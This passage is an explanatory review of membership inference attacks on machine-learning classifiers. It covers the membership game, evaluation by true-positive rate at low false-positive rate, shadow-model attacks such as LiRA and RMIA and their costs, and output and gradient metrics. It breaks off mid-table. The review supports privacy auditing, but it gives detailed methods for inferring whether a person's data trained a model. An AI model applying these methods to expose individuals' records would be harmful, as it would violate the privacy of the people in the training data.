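# Unsupervised membership inference without shadow models or auxiliary data

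## The membership question and the attacker who has only the model

Membership inference means using a trained machine-learning model to find out whether a particular example was in its training data. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hospital that trains a diagnostic model on thousands of patients' CT scans. Someone who has one patient's scan and can send images to the model wants to know whether that scan was used to train it.

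Someone who already has the scan may still learn more from membership, depending on who else is in the training set. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, trace the idea to medical studies with a case group and a control group. Everyone in the case group had a rare condition, so membership in it revealed the diagnosis. A model that a hospital trained only on HIV or cancer patients would reveal a patient's diagnosis in the same way, as Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) point out in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. If the hospital trained on sick and healthy patients together, membership reveals much less, perhaps only where the patient went for care. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed the best-known attacks and rate the threat as weak under realistic conditions. Auditors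 still use membership inference heavily because it is the simplest test of whether a model leaks its training data at all.

The word "example" also needs a definition. A medical scan can be a stack of slices, and *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) reports a test of whether one slice was in the training set. That is a narrower question than whether the training set contained any image of the same patient.

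### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the question into a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin, out of the attacker's sight.
3. Depending on the coin, the challenger hands over either a random example from the training set or a fresh one from the population.
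4. The attacker studies the example and the model, and answers "member" or "non-member".

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of winning, minus one, so random guessing scores 0. An attacker who never errs scores 1 or very slightly less, because a fresh draw can happen to match a training example. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same game but requires the fresh example to lie outside the training set.

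Members and non-members come from the same population here and differ only in the result of the coin flip. The example alone therefore gives no evidence of membership, and any advantage has to come from the model. If the members were last year's scans and the non-members this year's, an attacker could tell them apart by their dates without using the model.

The attacker knows the population's distribution in Yeom and colleagues' version of the game, and can draw as many further examples from it as they want in Carlini and colleagues' version. Many of the strongest attacks use such examples to train shadow models, which imitate the target. An attacker who has only the model cannot draw these examples.

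Researchers also rarely test attacks on one example at a time. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, rewrote the game to reflect an attacker with a pool of candidates. The challenger mixes some training examples with fresh ones and hands over the whole set, and the attacker picks out the supposed members. They also point out that once the attacker has the model's outputs on all the candidates, knowing that one is a member can help it judge the others, because the members jointly shaped the model. Before anyone queries the model, that knowledge doesn't help.

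### What the attacker can observe

The target model in most of this research is a classifier, which takes an input such as an image and returns a probability for each class. Confidence usually means the probability of the correct class, although some attacks use the highest probability, whatever the class. The loss penalizes low confidence and is usually the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3.

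Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss on the training examples. The gradient for an example lists how fast the loss on that example would change if each parameter moved slightly. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) explains why gradients leak information about membership. Every round of training pushes the gradients on the training examples towards zero but doesn't push directly on the gradients of other examples.

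An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read the outputs. One with white-box access can also read the parameters and compute gradients. Some black-box services return only the predicted class, without probabilities. *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also separates attackers who know each candidate's correct class from "blind" attackers, who do not. Blind attackers cannot compute the loss because it depends on the correct class, which may take a specialist to determine for medical images.

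White-box access can make membership inference much more accurate. Nasr and colleagues attacked a publicly available image classifier with 82% test accuracy. Their black-box attack judged membership correctly 54.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their white-box attack 74.3%. Both attacks had learned from examples of known membership, however, so the figures show how much membership information the gradients contain, not how much an attacker without such examples could extract. Access to the model is also separate from access to data. The attacker in *LeakBoost* (2026) has every parameter of the target but still needs auxiliary data from the same distribution to see how non-members behave.

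How much any of these quantities reveals depends heavily on overfitting. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran an attack with a single shadow model against several targets. One target was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, and 95% of the examples the attack classified as members were members. For a target with a 2-point gap, the figure was around 50%, no better than guessing. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, and that a model can leak membership without it.

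### Why an average score can mislead

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and an attack flags 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is 60% and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 40%. Yeom and colleagues' advantage is TPR minus FPR, here 0.2. Accuracy, the share of all 2,000 classifications that are right, is 60%. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are members, is also 60%, but it would fall if members were rarer in the pool.

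Most attacks give each example a score and label it a member if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The AUC summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues showed that accuracy can be a very misleading measure of an attack. They trained a classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The simplest attack, which flags every example whose loss is below a threshold, was 60% accurate. But when they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged only one non-member in a thousand, the attack found 0% of the members. It was right about only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its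 guesses should have been most reliable, but about all of the 1% with the highest loss. The attack could therefore identify some non-members with confidence, though attackers usually want to identify members.

Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show that accuracy can hide a serious breach. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time on everybody. Their accuracy is identical, but the first is a serious breach for a few people and the second is useless. AUC has the same weakness, because over half of it can come from thresholds at which the attack wrongly flags most non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

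That is the right measure for anyone who means to accuse or expose an individual. But a copyright owner who wants to find every work a developer may have used would put up with false alarms and worry about misses. For such cases, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, measure how many non-members an attack can rule out while missing almost no members.

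### What "no auxiliary data" can mean

Researchers mean quite different things by an attack without shadow models or auxiliary data. Each attacker in this table has more to work with than the one above it.

| What the attacker holds besides the target model | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| One example | A score, but no guide to what counts as high |
| An unlabelled candidate pool | Comparing candidates with one another |
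| A pool plus made-up non-members | Comparing candidates with inputs almost certainly outside the training set |
| A pool plus a public generator or held-out data | Comparing candidates with realistic inputs of the same kind |

Xue and colleagues' attack alters a single image step by step until the classifier gets it wrong, and counts the steps. Members tend to need more steps than non-members, so the attack compares the count with a preset threshold. Xue and colleagues write that the target example is sufficient to run the attack. It is enough to get the count, but one example is not enough to choose the threshold.

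Salem and colleagues ran into the same problem. One of their attackers trains no model and uses only the highest probability the target returns. This gave an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets, but AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and no fixed threshold worked well on all the datasets. They therefore queried the target with 1,000 random inputs, treated those as non-members, and set the threshold near the top of the resulting range of highest probabilities. Strictly, that attacker has made-up non-members and no pool, so it falls between the rows of the table.

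An attacker with a pool of candidates can try to separate members from non-members by comparing the candidates with one another. Nasr and colleagues describe an "unsupervised" attacker whose data partly overlap the training set but who doesn't know which examples overlap. This attacker reduces several metrics for each candidate to one number and clusters the numbers into two groups. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) use "no auxiliary knowledge" to describe an attacker who also has a pool, along with white-box access to the model. Their attack looks for the weighted sum of the candidates' gradients that best reproduces the model's parameters, and treats a large weight as a sign of membership. The attacker need not know what share of the pool are members or how the developer trained the model, and the non-members may even come from a different population. However, the pool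 must contain a fair part of the training set. They call the attack competitive when the pool covers 10% of the training set and superior when coverage is high.

Hui and colleagues add non-members that the attacker makes by distorting existing images, for instance with a filter that picks out edges. The distorted images are very unlikely to have been in anyone's training set. A variant for attackers who cannot send such inputs to the model starts by splitting the pool roughly in two, either by clustering or by each item's highest predicted probability.

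Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) interpret having only the model most loosely. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, they say that their attack uses "nothing beyond the target model itself". They train no other model, but they judge each image by comparing it with similar images, taken either from a held-out test set or from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. A test set from the same distribution, known to contain no members, is auxiliary data in the ordinary sense, and very good auxiliary data. The generator is easier for an attacker to get, since anyone can download it, but it has to suit the kind of data under attack. The attack in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) also uses no shadow models and doesn't require knowing the target's architecture, but it needs data from outside the training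 set to learn what scores non-members normally get.

Similar wording is also used for attackers who are not on this ladder. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guepin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) removes "the auxiliary data assumption", but its target is a generator of artificial records, and the attacker works from the records it produces. *PANORAMIA* (2024) describes an audit without retraining in which a generator supplies the non-members, but the auditor has to start with known members.

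Clustering needs a pool of examples, because a single example cannot form two groups. The pool also has to contain both members and non-members, because an algorithm set to find two groups will return two even if every example is a non-member.

### The part that needs replacing

Chen and colleagues split an attack into parts by writing the membership score as C(v(x, f; K)), where x is the example and f is the target model. The representation v turns the model's behaviour on the example into one or more numbers, such as its loss. The auxiliary knowledge K is any outside information the attacker brings. The classifier C, which can be as simple as a threshold, converts the numbers into a membership decision.

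Chen and colleagues sort nine well-known attacks this way, and K is not empty for any of them. Six use shadow models and three use reference data, meaning examples that stand in for non-members. Hui and colleagues' attack is one of those three because it uses made-up images. The framework has an "audit mode", where the auditor knows the true membership labels, and a more realistic "attack mode", where the attacker does not. Even in attack mode the attacker has auxiliary data from the same distribution as the training set, so neither mode covers an attacker who has only a model and an unlabelled pool.

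This attacker has to replace K, and its absence affects the classifier more than the metric. The attacker can still use a plain metric such as the loss, which comes directly from the target model if the attacker knows the correct class, but cannot use a metric that compares the target with shadow models. The attacker can also still classify with a threshold, but no longer has the labelled examples that showed where to set it.

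Clustering can restore the dividing line between members and non-members by finding a gap in the pool, but the attacker needs a separate rule to decide which side the members are on. Nasr and colleagues label the cluster with the larger gradients as non-members. They base this rule on their account of how training works rather than on any labelled example.

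## Why shadow models can be out of reach

Shadow models supply the membership labels that an unlabelled pool lacks. The attacker doesn't know which examples the target was trained on, but they trained the shadow models themselves and know exactly which examples they used. They can therefore study how training on an example changes a model's output for that example.

### Shadow training

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the technique. Their attack on a classifier goes like this:

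1. The attacker collects data that resemble the target's training data. For each shadow model, the attacker draws a training set and an equally large test set from them.
2. The attacker trains each shadow model the way the developer trained the target. If the target came from a cloud service that hides its methods, the attacker uses the same service.
3. The attacker runs each shadow model on both of its sets, and labels the outputs "in" for the training set and "out" for the test set.
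4. The attacker trains an attack model for each class on these labelled outputs. It takes a list of class probabilities and returns "in" or "out".
5. The attacker sends the candidate to the real target and passes the resulting probabilities to the attack model for the candidate's class.

Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. In one test, the target models sorted 10,000 shopping records into 100 purchase styles. The attack's median precision across classes was 94% against a model from Google's cloud service and 74% against one from Amazon's service with default settings.

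They also generated shadow data using the target itself. The attacker starts with a random shopping record, changes some entries at random, and keeps the change if the target's probability for a chosen class doesn't fall. The attacker repeats this until the target assigns the record to that class with high confidence, then adds the record to the shadow data. Using only these synthetic records, the attack on the Google model was still 90% accurate, so an attacker with no data can sometimes still train shadow models. But each record had only 600 yes-or-no entries, and Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail on high-resolution images.

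### From one rule per class to one test per example

An attack model of this kind learns a single rule for each class. Carlini and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10 against a target that overfit much less than the original targets. The attack found 0.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is barely better than guessing.

Examples differ in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss on individual images, with and without the image in the training set. Some images had a low loss even in models trained without them, while others had a high loss unless the model had trained on them. A low loss is therefore almost no evidence of membership for an easy image, but the same loss can be strong evidence for a hard one.

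Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, runs a separate statistical test for each example. It starts by rescaling the confidence p in the correct class:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1. Logit scaling spreads them out, so a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. After scaling, the scores that different models give the same image roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, which a mean and a variance describe completely.

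In the offline version, the attacker trains shadow models without the candidate. These are the "out" models for that candidate. The attacker computes φ for each one, takes the mean μ_out and the variance σ²_out, and calculates

Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > φ(f(x)_y)], where Z ~ N(μ_out, σ²_out)

f(x)_y is the target's confidence in the correct class y for example x. The probability in the formula is the chance that a model trained without x would give y higher confidence than the target does. If that chance is tiny, Λ is close to 1 and x is probably a member.

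Suppose, for example, that the target has a confidence of 0.99 on both a sharp photograph of a ship and a blurry one of a frog, so φ is 4.6 for each. An attack that uses only the loss would give the two photographs the same score. Among models trained without the ship, φ averages 4.5 on that photograph, with a standard deviation of 1. Λ is then about 0.54, so the target's confidence is typical of models that were not trained on it. Among models trained without the frog, φ averages 0 on that photograph, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and Λ is about 0.999.

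The online version also trains "in" models, with the candidate in their training sets, and fits a second Gaussian to their scores. The membership score becomes a ratio of two probability densities:

Λ = p(φ | N(μ_in, σ²_in)) / p(φ | N(μ_out, σ²_out))

The attacker can use the same set of shadow models for every candidate in the pool. If each model trains on a random half of the pool, every candidate has both "in" models and "out" models. With 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10, the online attack found 8.4% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, and the offline attack found 7.1%.

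Shadow models provide per-example calibration, an estimate of how an example would score if the target had not trained on it. Carlini and colleagues showed how much the offline attack depends on this estimate by adding its components one at a time. Without the estimate, logit scaling and extra queries on mirrored and shifted copies of the image raised the plain loss attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from zero to only 0.1%, the same as guessing. Comparing each loss with the average loss of the "out" models, which were not trained on the example, raised the TPR to 1.3% on its own. Adding logit scaling to that comparison raised it to 4.7%, and the extra queries raised it to 7.1%. Fitting a Gaussian to the scores added nothing in the offline attack, though it helped a lot in the online one.

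The number that an attacker with only the target lacks is μ_out.

### What the training costs

Nearly all the compute in a shadow-model attack goes to training the shadow models, so the total is roughly the number of shadow models times the compute for one training run. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed offline LiRA on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and training took 14.22 of the 14.30 hours.

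An attacker can't avoid much of the computation by training only a few shadow models. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64 models, but the online attack weakened quickly below that number because a handful of scores is too few to fit a Gaussian. Estimating one variance for all examples, instead of one for each, makes the attack weaken less when there are few models.

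For small image classifiers, shadow models take a tolerable amount of compute. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that 64 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took between 5.8 and 53.2 GPU-hours (hours of work for one processor) on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, depending on the network. Du, Chen and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 models and a 50-layer network, which took 142 hours (about six days) on CIFAR-10 and 285 hours on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

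Six days is a short time to spend on a single research result, but it makes routine checks difficult. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) describes secure research environments that hold sensitive records and must check a model for leaks before releasing it. They may have many candidate models to screen, and each one needs its own set of shadow models. Preen and Smith call retraining the main obstacle to large-scale auditing with shadow-model attacks.

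Training many shadow models is especially demanding for language models. Dodd and colleagues estimate that LiRA with 127 shadow models takes 9 GPU-hours for a GPT-2 model with 10 million parameters, 126 for one with 140 million, and 932 for one with 1,018 million. They had no training logs to consult, so they used a standard rule of thumb, by which training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and assumed that the A100 runs at 40% of its top speed. All the models trained on the same amount of text, about 540 million tokens, so the estimates rise in proportion to the number of parameters.

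That is very little text by the standards of commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens. By the same rule, training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. (The arithmetic in this example is not from any of these papers.) Training 127 such shadow models would take about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, which would keep 10,000 A100s busy for about 20 years at the speed Dodd and colleagues assume. Newer chips would shorten the wait, but the attacker would still need 127 times the computation used to train the target.

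### What the attacker has to know

Even an attacker who can afford to train shadow models needs to know roughly how the developer trained the target and on what kind of data, because a shadow model is only useful if it resembles the target.

Small mismatches between the shadow models and the target do little harm. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the two had no training examples in common, as long as the data came from the same distribution. Using the wrong optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, barely mattered. A slightly different network also made little difference. With 18-layer or 50-layer shadow models against a 34-layer target, the TPR fell from 5% to 4%. A wrong guess about data augmentation, the mirroring and shifting of images during training, did the most harm. Training the shadow models on images from a different source also lowered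 the TPR at low FPRs, but it raised the AUC, which Carlini and colleagues could not explain.

Golbari and colleagues tested larger gaps in the attacker's knowledge, one at a time and then together. They attacked 18-layer classifiers using 256 shadow models, each trained on a random half of the candidate pool. The table gives LiRA's results on CINIC-10, which extends CIFAR-10 with images from ImageNet.

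| What the attacker lacks | TPR at 0.01% FPR | TPR at 0% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.59% | 5.03% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.47% |
| Matching data | 3.73% | 1.84% |
| The share of members in the pool | 5.70% | 2.82% |
| All three | 2.27% | 0.66% |

To test unknown training settings, Golbari and colleagues trained the shadow models for 100 passes over the data instead of 400, with different values for the batch size, learning rate and weight decay. To test unmatched data, they trained the shadow models on a pool that mixed 30,000 images of the kind used to train the target with 20,000 from a collection that was not used to train it.

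The share of members matters because the attacker's guess at it determines the size of each shadow model's training set. The attacker assumes that half the pool are members and trains each shadow model on half the pool. In this test the pool held 80,000 images, so each shadow model trained on 40,000, but the target had trained on only 25,000. A model with more training data usually overfits less, so the shadow models' scores for members and non-members don't match the target's.

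LiRA found about 1,900 of the target's 25,000 members at the 0.01% FPR when the attacker had all three pieces of knowledge, and about 570 when it had none. Those 570 are 2.27% of the members, which is still over 200 times what guessing would find at that FPR, and the AUC was still 0.88. The exact figures are uncertain, because an FPR of 0.01% allows only five or six false alarms even with 55,000 non-members in the pool. Golbari and colleagues were also arguing for their own attack, which trains no shadow models. Still, in both their tests and Carlini and colleagues' milder ones, unmatched data made the attack worse at identifying members with confidence.

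The experiment also shows that having no auxiliary data does not always rule out shadow models. The attackers had no data outside the pool, but they could still run LiRA by training shadow models on the pool itself. An attacker with a large pool and the correct class of every item in it may therefore need no auxiliary data, but still lacks the budget and the target's training recipe. A pool of a few hundred medical scans, however, is probably too small to train a model that resembles the target.

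### Classes the attacker has no examples of

Shadow models fail much more completely when the attacker has no data from a whole class. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case where the law makes this unavoidable. Child-safety auditors want to know whether a developer trained a model on images of child sexual abuse, but almost nobody may lawfully hold such images, so the auditors cannot train shadow models on them. The police might have a few images that they could test but not train on.

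Thaker and colleagues imitated this with harmless data. They gave the attacker data from 19 of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes and tested the attack on the missing class. They repeated this for each class, using offline LiRA with 16 shadow models. On average, LiRA found 1.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, hardly more than the 1% that guessing would find. For many classes, it was no better than applying one fixed threshold to all examples.

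The cause is in μ_out. A classifier that has never trained on a class gives that class a probability close to zero. Say the shadow models' confidence in the missing class is 0.0001, which is −9.2 on the logit scale. The target did train on that class, and can easily have a confidence of 0.6 in it, or 0.4 on the logit scale, for an image outside its training set. Because this gap is so large, LiRA classifies the image as a member, and it does the same for nearly every image in the class. The shadow models also give all these images about the same very low score, so their scores no longer separate easy images from hard ones. Training more shadow models on the same data won't restore that calibration.

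Thaker and colleagues got better results without shadow models by adapting the quantile regression attack of Bertran and colleagues. This attack trains one extra model to predict, from the image, the score on the target model that only 1% of non-members would exceed. It found 3.8% of the missing class's members at an FPR of 1%, and in the class where it did best, it found up to 11 times as many as the shadow-model attacks. The extra model learns from the target's scores, and the target was trained on every class, so what the extra model learns about difficulty in one class can carry over to another. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attack found about 3.8% of members in the missing classes at the same FPR, whether the attacker lacked 100 classes or 900.

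Finding 3.8% of members at a 1% FPR is a weak result in absolute terms. Each CIFAR-100 class had only about 500 non-members, so the threshold is set by about five false positives. The quantile attack also needs auxiliary data, which here came from the other classes. But the comparison shows that an attack can be calibrated without shadow models, and that in this case the alternative works better.

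### Cheaper shadow models

Researchers know how expensive LiRA is, and several newer attacks get more out of each model. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed one, RMIA, that can run with a single shadow model. It compares the candidate x with many other examples z from the same population, which the target did not train on. For each pair it computes

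LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

where Pr(x | θ) is the target's confidence in the correct class of x, and Pr(x) is the average confidence of the shadow models. The membership score is the share of the z examples for which this ratio reaches a chosen threshold of 1 or more. Suppose the target has a confidence of 0.99 on the candidate and the shadow models average 0.5, a ratio of 1.98. For some z the figures are 0.90 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.02. LR is then about 1.9, so this z counts in favour of membership at a threshold of 1 but not at 2.

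The comparison examples partly replace LiRA's extra shadow models by showing how much the target's confidence normally differs from a shadow model's when the example is not a member. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that, with a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's AUC is at least 25% higher than LiRA's and its TPR at an FPR of zero is about ten times as high. Across the image classifiers that Dodd and colleagues tested, RMIA with two shadow models took a median of 0.64 GPU-hours, while LiRA with 64 took 20.6.

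RMIA's performance seems to depend on the target. In Golbari and colleagues' experiment, it found only 0.24% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, even with full knowledge and 256 shadow models, while LiRA found 7.59%. They suspect the difference comes from how they trained their targets, and that RMIA may not carry over well to other setups. RMIA also does badly on missing classes, because it divides by the shadow models' confidence, and the ratio becomes very large when that confidence is close to zero. Thaker and colleagues gave RMIA comparison examples from the missing class, which a real attacker would seldom have, and it still often did worse than LiRA.

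The imitative attack of Du and colleagues makes the shadow models resemble the target more closely, so that fewer will do. Ordinary shadow models vary a great deal from one to the next, because their training takes no account of the particular target, and the attacker needs many of them to average out the noise. An imitative model begins by learning to reproduce the target's probabilities on the attacker's data. It then serves as an "out" model. The attacker next trains it for a further 20 passes on selected examples with their correct classes, 100 from each class, to see how scores change once an example is in the training set. The candidate's score is

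Λ = (s − s_out)² − (s − s_in)²

where s is the target's scaled confidence on the candidate, s_out is the imitative models' average before the extra training, and s_in is their average afterwards on the selected examples of the candidate's class. A high value means that the target's score is closer to what the attacker expects for a member.

Ten imitative models took 6.7 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 142 hours for LiRA. They identified 1.45% of members at a false positive rate of 0.001%, compared with 0.30% for offline LiRA. Each imitative model takes slightly longer to train than an ordinary shadow model, so all the time saved comes from training 10 models instead of 256.

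The proxy attack, from Du and colleagues' earlier paper on cascading and proxy attacks, reduces computation in a different way, by letting the attacker judge new candidates without retraining. An attacker who trains shadow models before seeing the candidates has no "in" models for them. The proxy attack instead uses the scores of similar examples that were in the shadow models' training sets to estimate how the candidate would score as a member. But the recommended number of shadow models is still 256, and the attack took 143 hours on CIFAR-10, the same as LiRA. The cascading attack in the same paper needs more computation, because it treats the candidates it is surest are members as known members and trains a new round of shadow models with them included. This raised LiRA's TPR on MNIST more than fivefold at an FPR of 0.001%.

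| Attack | Models to train | Data and access needed |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, online | 256 in most tests, 64 for ImageNet | A large pool that includes the candidates |
| LiRA, offline | 128 in most tests, 32 for ImageNet | Other data like the target's training data |
| RMIA | 1 or more | The same, plus known non-members for comparison |
| Imitative | 10 | The same as offline LiRA, plus the target's full probabilities on those data |
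| Proxy | 256 | The same as offline LiRA, with examples similar to each candidate |

All of these attacks need at least one shadow model, and for a large target even one is too many. Training RMIA's single shadow model for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter target would take another 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as the developer used to train the target. A smaller shadow model would take less compute but would resemble the target less. The attacker would also need trillions of tokens of similar text to train a full-sized copy, and some further text that they know the developer did not use.

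## The measurements that describe each example

Without shadow models, an attacker has to describe each candidate using only what the target model computes for it. Most of the usual metrics come from a single query. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and returns the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one photograph. In the formulas below, p_i is the probability of class i, y is the correct class and p_y is the model's confidence in the correct class.

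### Metrics from the model's output

Correctness is the crudest metric:

C = 1 if the class with the highest probability is y, and 0 otherwise

Correctness works even when a service hides its probabilities, because an attacker who knows the correct class only has to see the predicted one. With many queries to such a service, the attacker can also get a finer measurement, which is how much the photograph must be altered before the predicted class changes. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the attack that measured alteration inferred membership with 94.0% accuracy, against 83.8% for correctness. The target models overfit badly, with 100% accuracy on the training images and about 33% on new ones, so almost any metric did well.

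Computing the confidence p_y or the loss −ln p_y requires both the correct class and the probabilities. The two are the same measurement on different scales, so every threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and doesn't involve the correct class at all:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K classes have equal shares. Nasr and colleagues divide it by ln K so that it runs from 0 to 1. (The formula printed in their paper lacks its minus sign.)

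Ignoring the correct class has a cost. A model that gives the right class a probability of 1 has zero entropy, and so does a model that gives a wrong class a probability of 1. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, designed a modified entropy to fix this:

M = −(1 − p_y) ln p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i ln(1 − p_i)

M is lower when the correct class has a higher probability and higher when any wrong class does. It is 0 when the correct class has probability 1 and infinite when a wrong class has probability 1.

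The attacker can also keep the probabilities themselves, sorted from largest to smallest, or only the top few. Sorting discards which class each probability belongs to, so the first number in the list means the same thing for every photograph. When He and colleagues gave a neural attack model the sorted list instead of the unsorted one, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 95.3% to 97.5%. The top three probabilities alone gave 97.4%.

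The table lists every metric for the example photograph, calculated once assuming it shows a cat and once assuming it shows a dog.

| Metric | What the model must return | Correct class needed | If it shows a cat | If it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Predicted class | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | Probabilities | Yes | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Loss | Probabilities | Yes | 0.36 | 1.61 |
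| Entropy | Probabilities | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Modified entropy | Probabilities | Yes | 0.16 | 2.14 |
| Sorted top two | Probabilities | No | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2 |

A blind attacker could use the predicted class instead of the correct one. Every value would then come from the cat column, even for photographs of dogs.

How much modified entropy improves on entropy depends on how often the model is wrong. Song and Mittal attacked a classifier of location records that got 39% of new examples wrong. Attack accuracy was 61.6% with entropy and 78.1% with modified entropy. On a CIFAR-100 network that got 17% of new images wrong, the figures were 73.3% and 73.6%.

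### How training moves the metrics

Training lowers the average loss on the training examples by pushing p_y towards 1. Because the probabilities sum to 1, those of the wrong classes fall towards 0. Correctness becomes 1, both kinds of entropy shrink, and the sorted list of probabilities approaches 1, 0, 0. Examples outside the training set change in the same way only to the extent that the model generalizes to them.

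Whether members score higher or lower than non-members on a measurement can depend on how the model was trained, though. Some developers use label smoothing, which trains the model to be less than fully confident. In one of He and colleagues' settings, the training target was a probability of 0.2 on the correct class and about 0.008 on each of the other 99. Those probabilities have an entropy of 4.2, close to the maximum of 4.6, so an attacker who assumed that members have low entropy could mistake them for non-members. With smoothing, the best attack's accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.8%, which He and colleagues attribute to members' wrong-class probabilities being more even than non-members'.

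The simplest attack based on these metrics, by Yeom and colleagues, flags an example as a member if its loss is below the model's average training loss. Developers often publish this average, but an attacker who doesn't know it has to find the threshold some other way. The attack needs one query per example and no shadow models. On pools with equal numbers of members and non-members, it found over 99% of the members, with a precision of 50.5% on MNIST, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. At that recall, the precision on CIFAR-10 means the attack also flagged about 44% of the non-members.

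Yeom and colleagues also proved how overfitting limits a related attack. If the loss can never exceed B, an attacker can answer "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. The attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) is then exactly

advantage = (average loss on new examples − average loss on training examples) / B

If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, then B equals 1 and this becomes the correctness attack. Its advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network that Song and Mittal attacked was 100% accurate on its training images and 83% on new ones, so the theorem predicts an advantage of 0.17 and an attack accuracy of 58.5%, which is what they measured.

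Confidence gave 73.7% on the same network. A right answer counts the same for correctness whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.999, but much of the difference between members and non-members lies in that range. However, Song and Mittal used a shadow model to choose a separate confidence threshold for each class, so an attacker without a shadow model should expect a lower figure.

### What gradients add

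An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss and reduce it to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

G = ‖∂L/∂W‖

L is the loss and W the model's parameters. Like the loss, G requires the correct class.

The gradient for the last layer's weights shows what is new here. In a standard classifier its norm is a product of two factors:

‖∂L/∂W_last‖ = ‖p − e_y‖ × ‖a‖

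Here p is the list of probabilities, e_y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and a is the list of activations, the numbers that the last layer receives from the layer before. For the example photograph, the first factor is 0.37 if it shows a cat and 1.07 if it shows a dog. An attacker could work out the first factor from the output alone, but the second factor is not in the output. Two photographs can have identical probabilities but different gradients because their activations differ. The gradients of earlier layers depend on still more of the network's internal state.

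Nasr and colleagues give another reason to expect gradients to differ between members and non-members. A gradient has one entry per parameter, and a model often has millions of parameters, far more than it has training examples. So training can make the outputs for non-members resemble those for members without making their gradients similar. In a classifier of shopping records, they found that gradient norms fell during training for members but not for non-members.

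They then trained neural attack models on outputs and on gradients. The last column of the table gives the accuracy Song and Mittal, using only confidence, later got on three of the same targets.

| Target | Neural attack on outputs | Neural attack on gradients | Confidence, one threshold per class |
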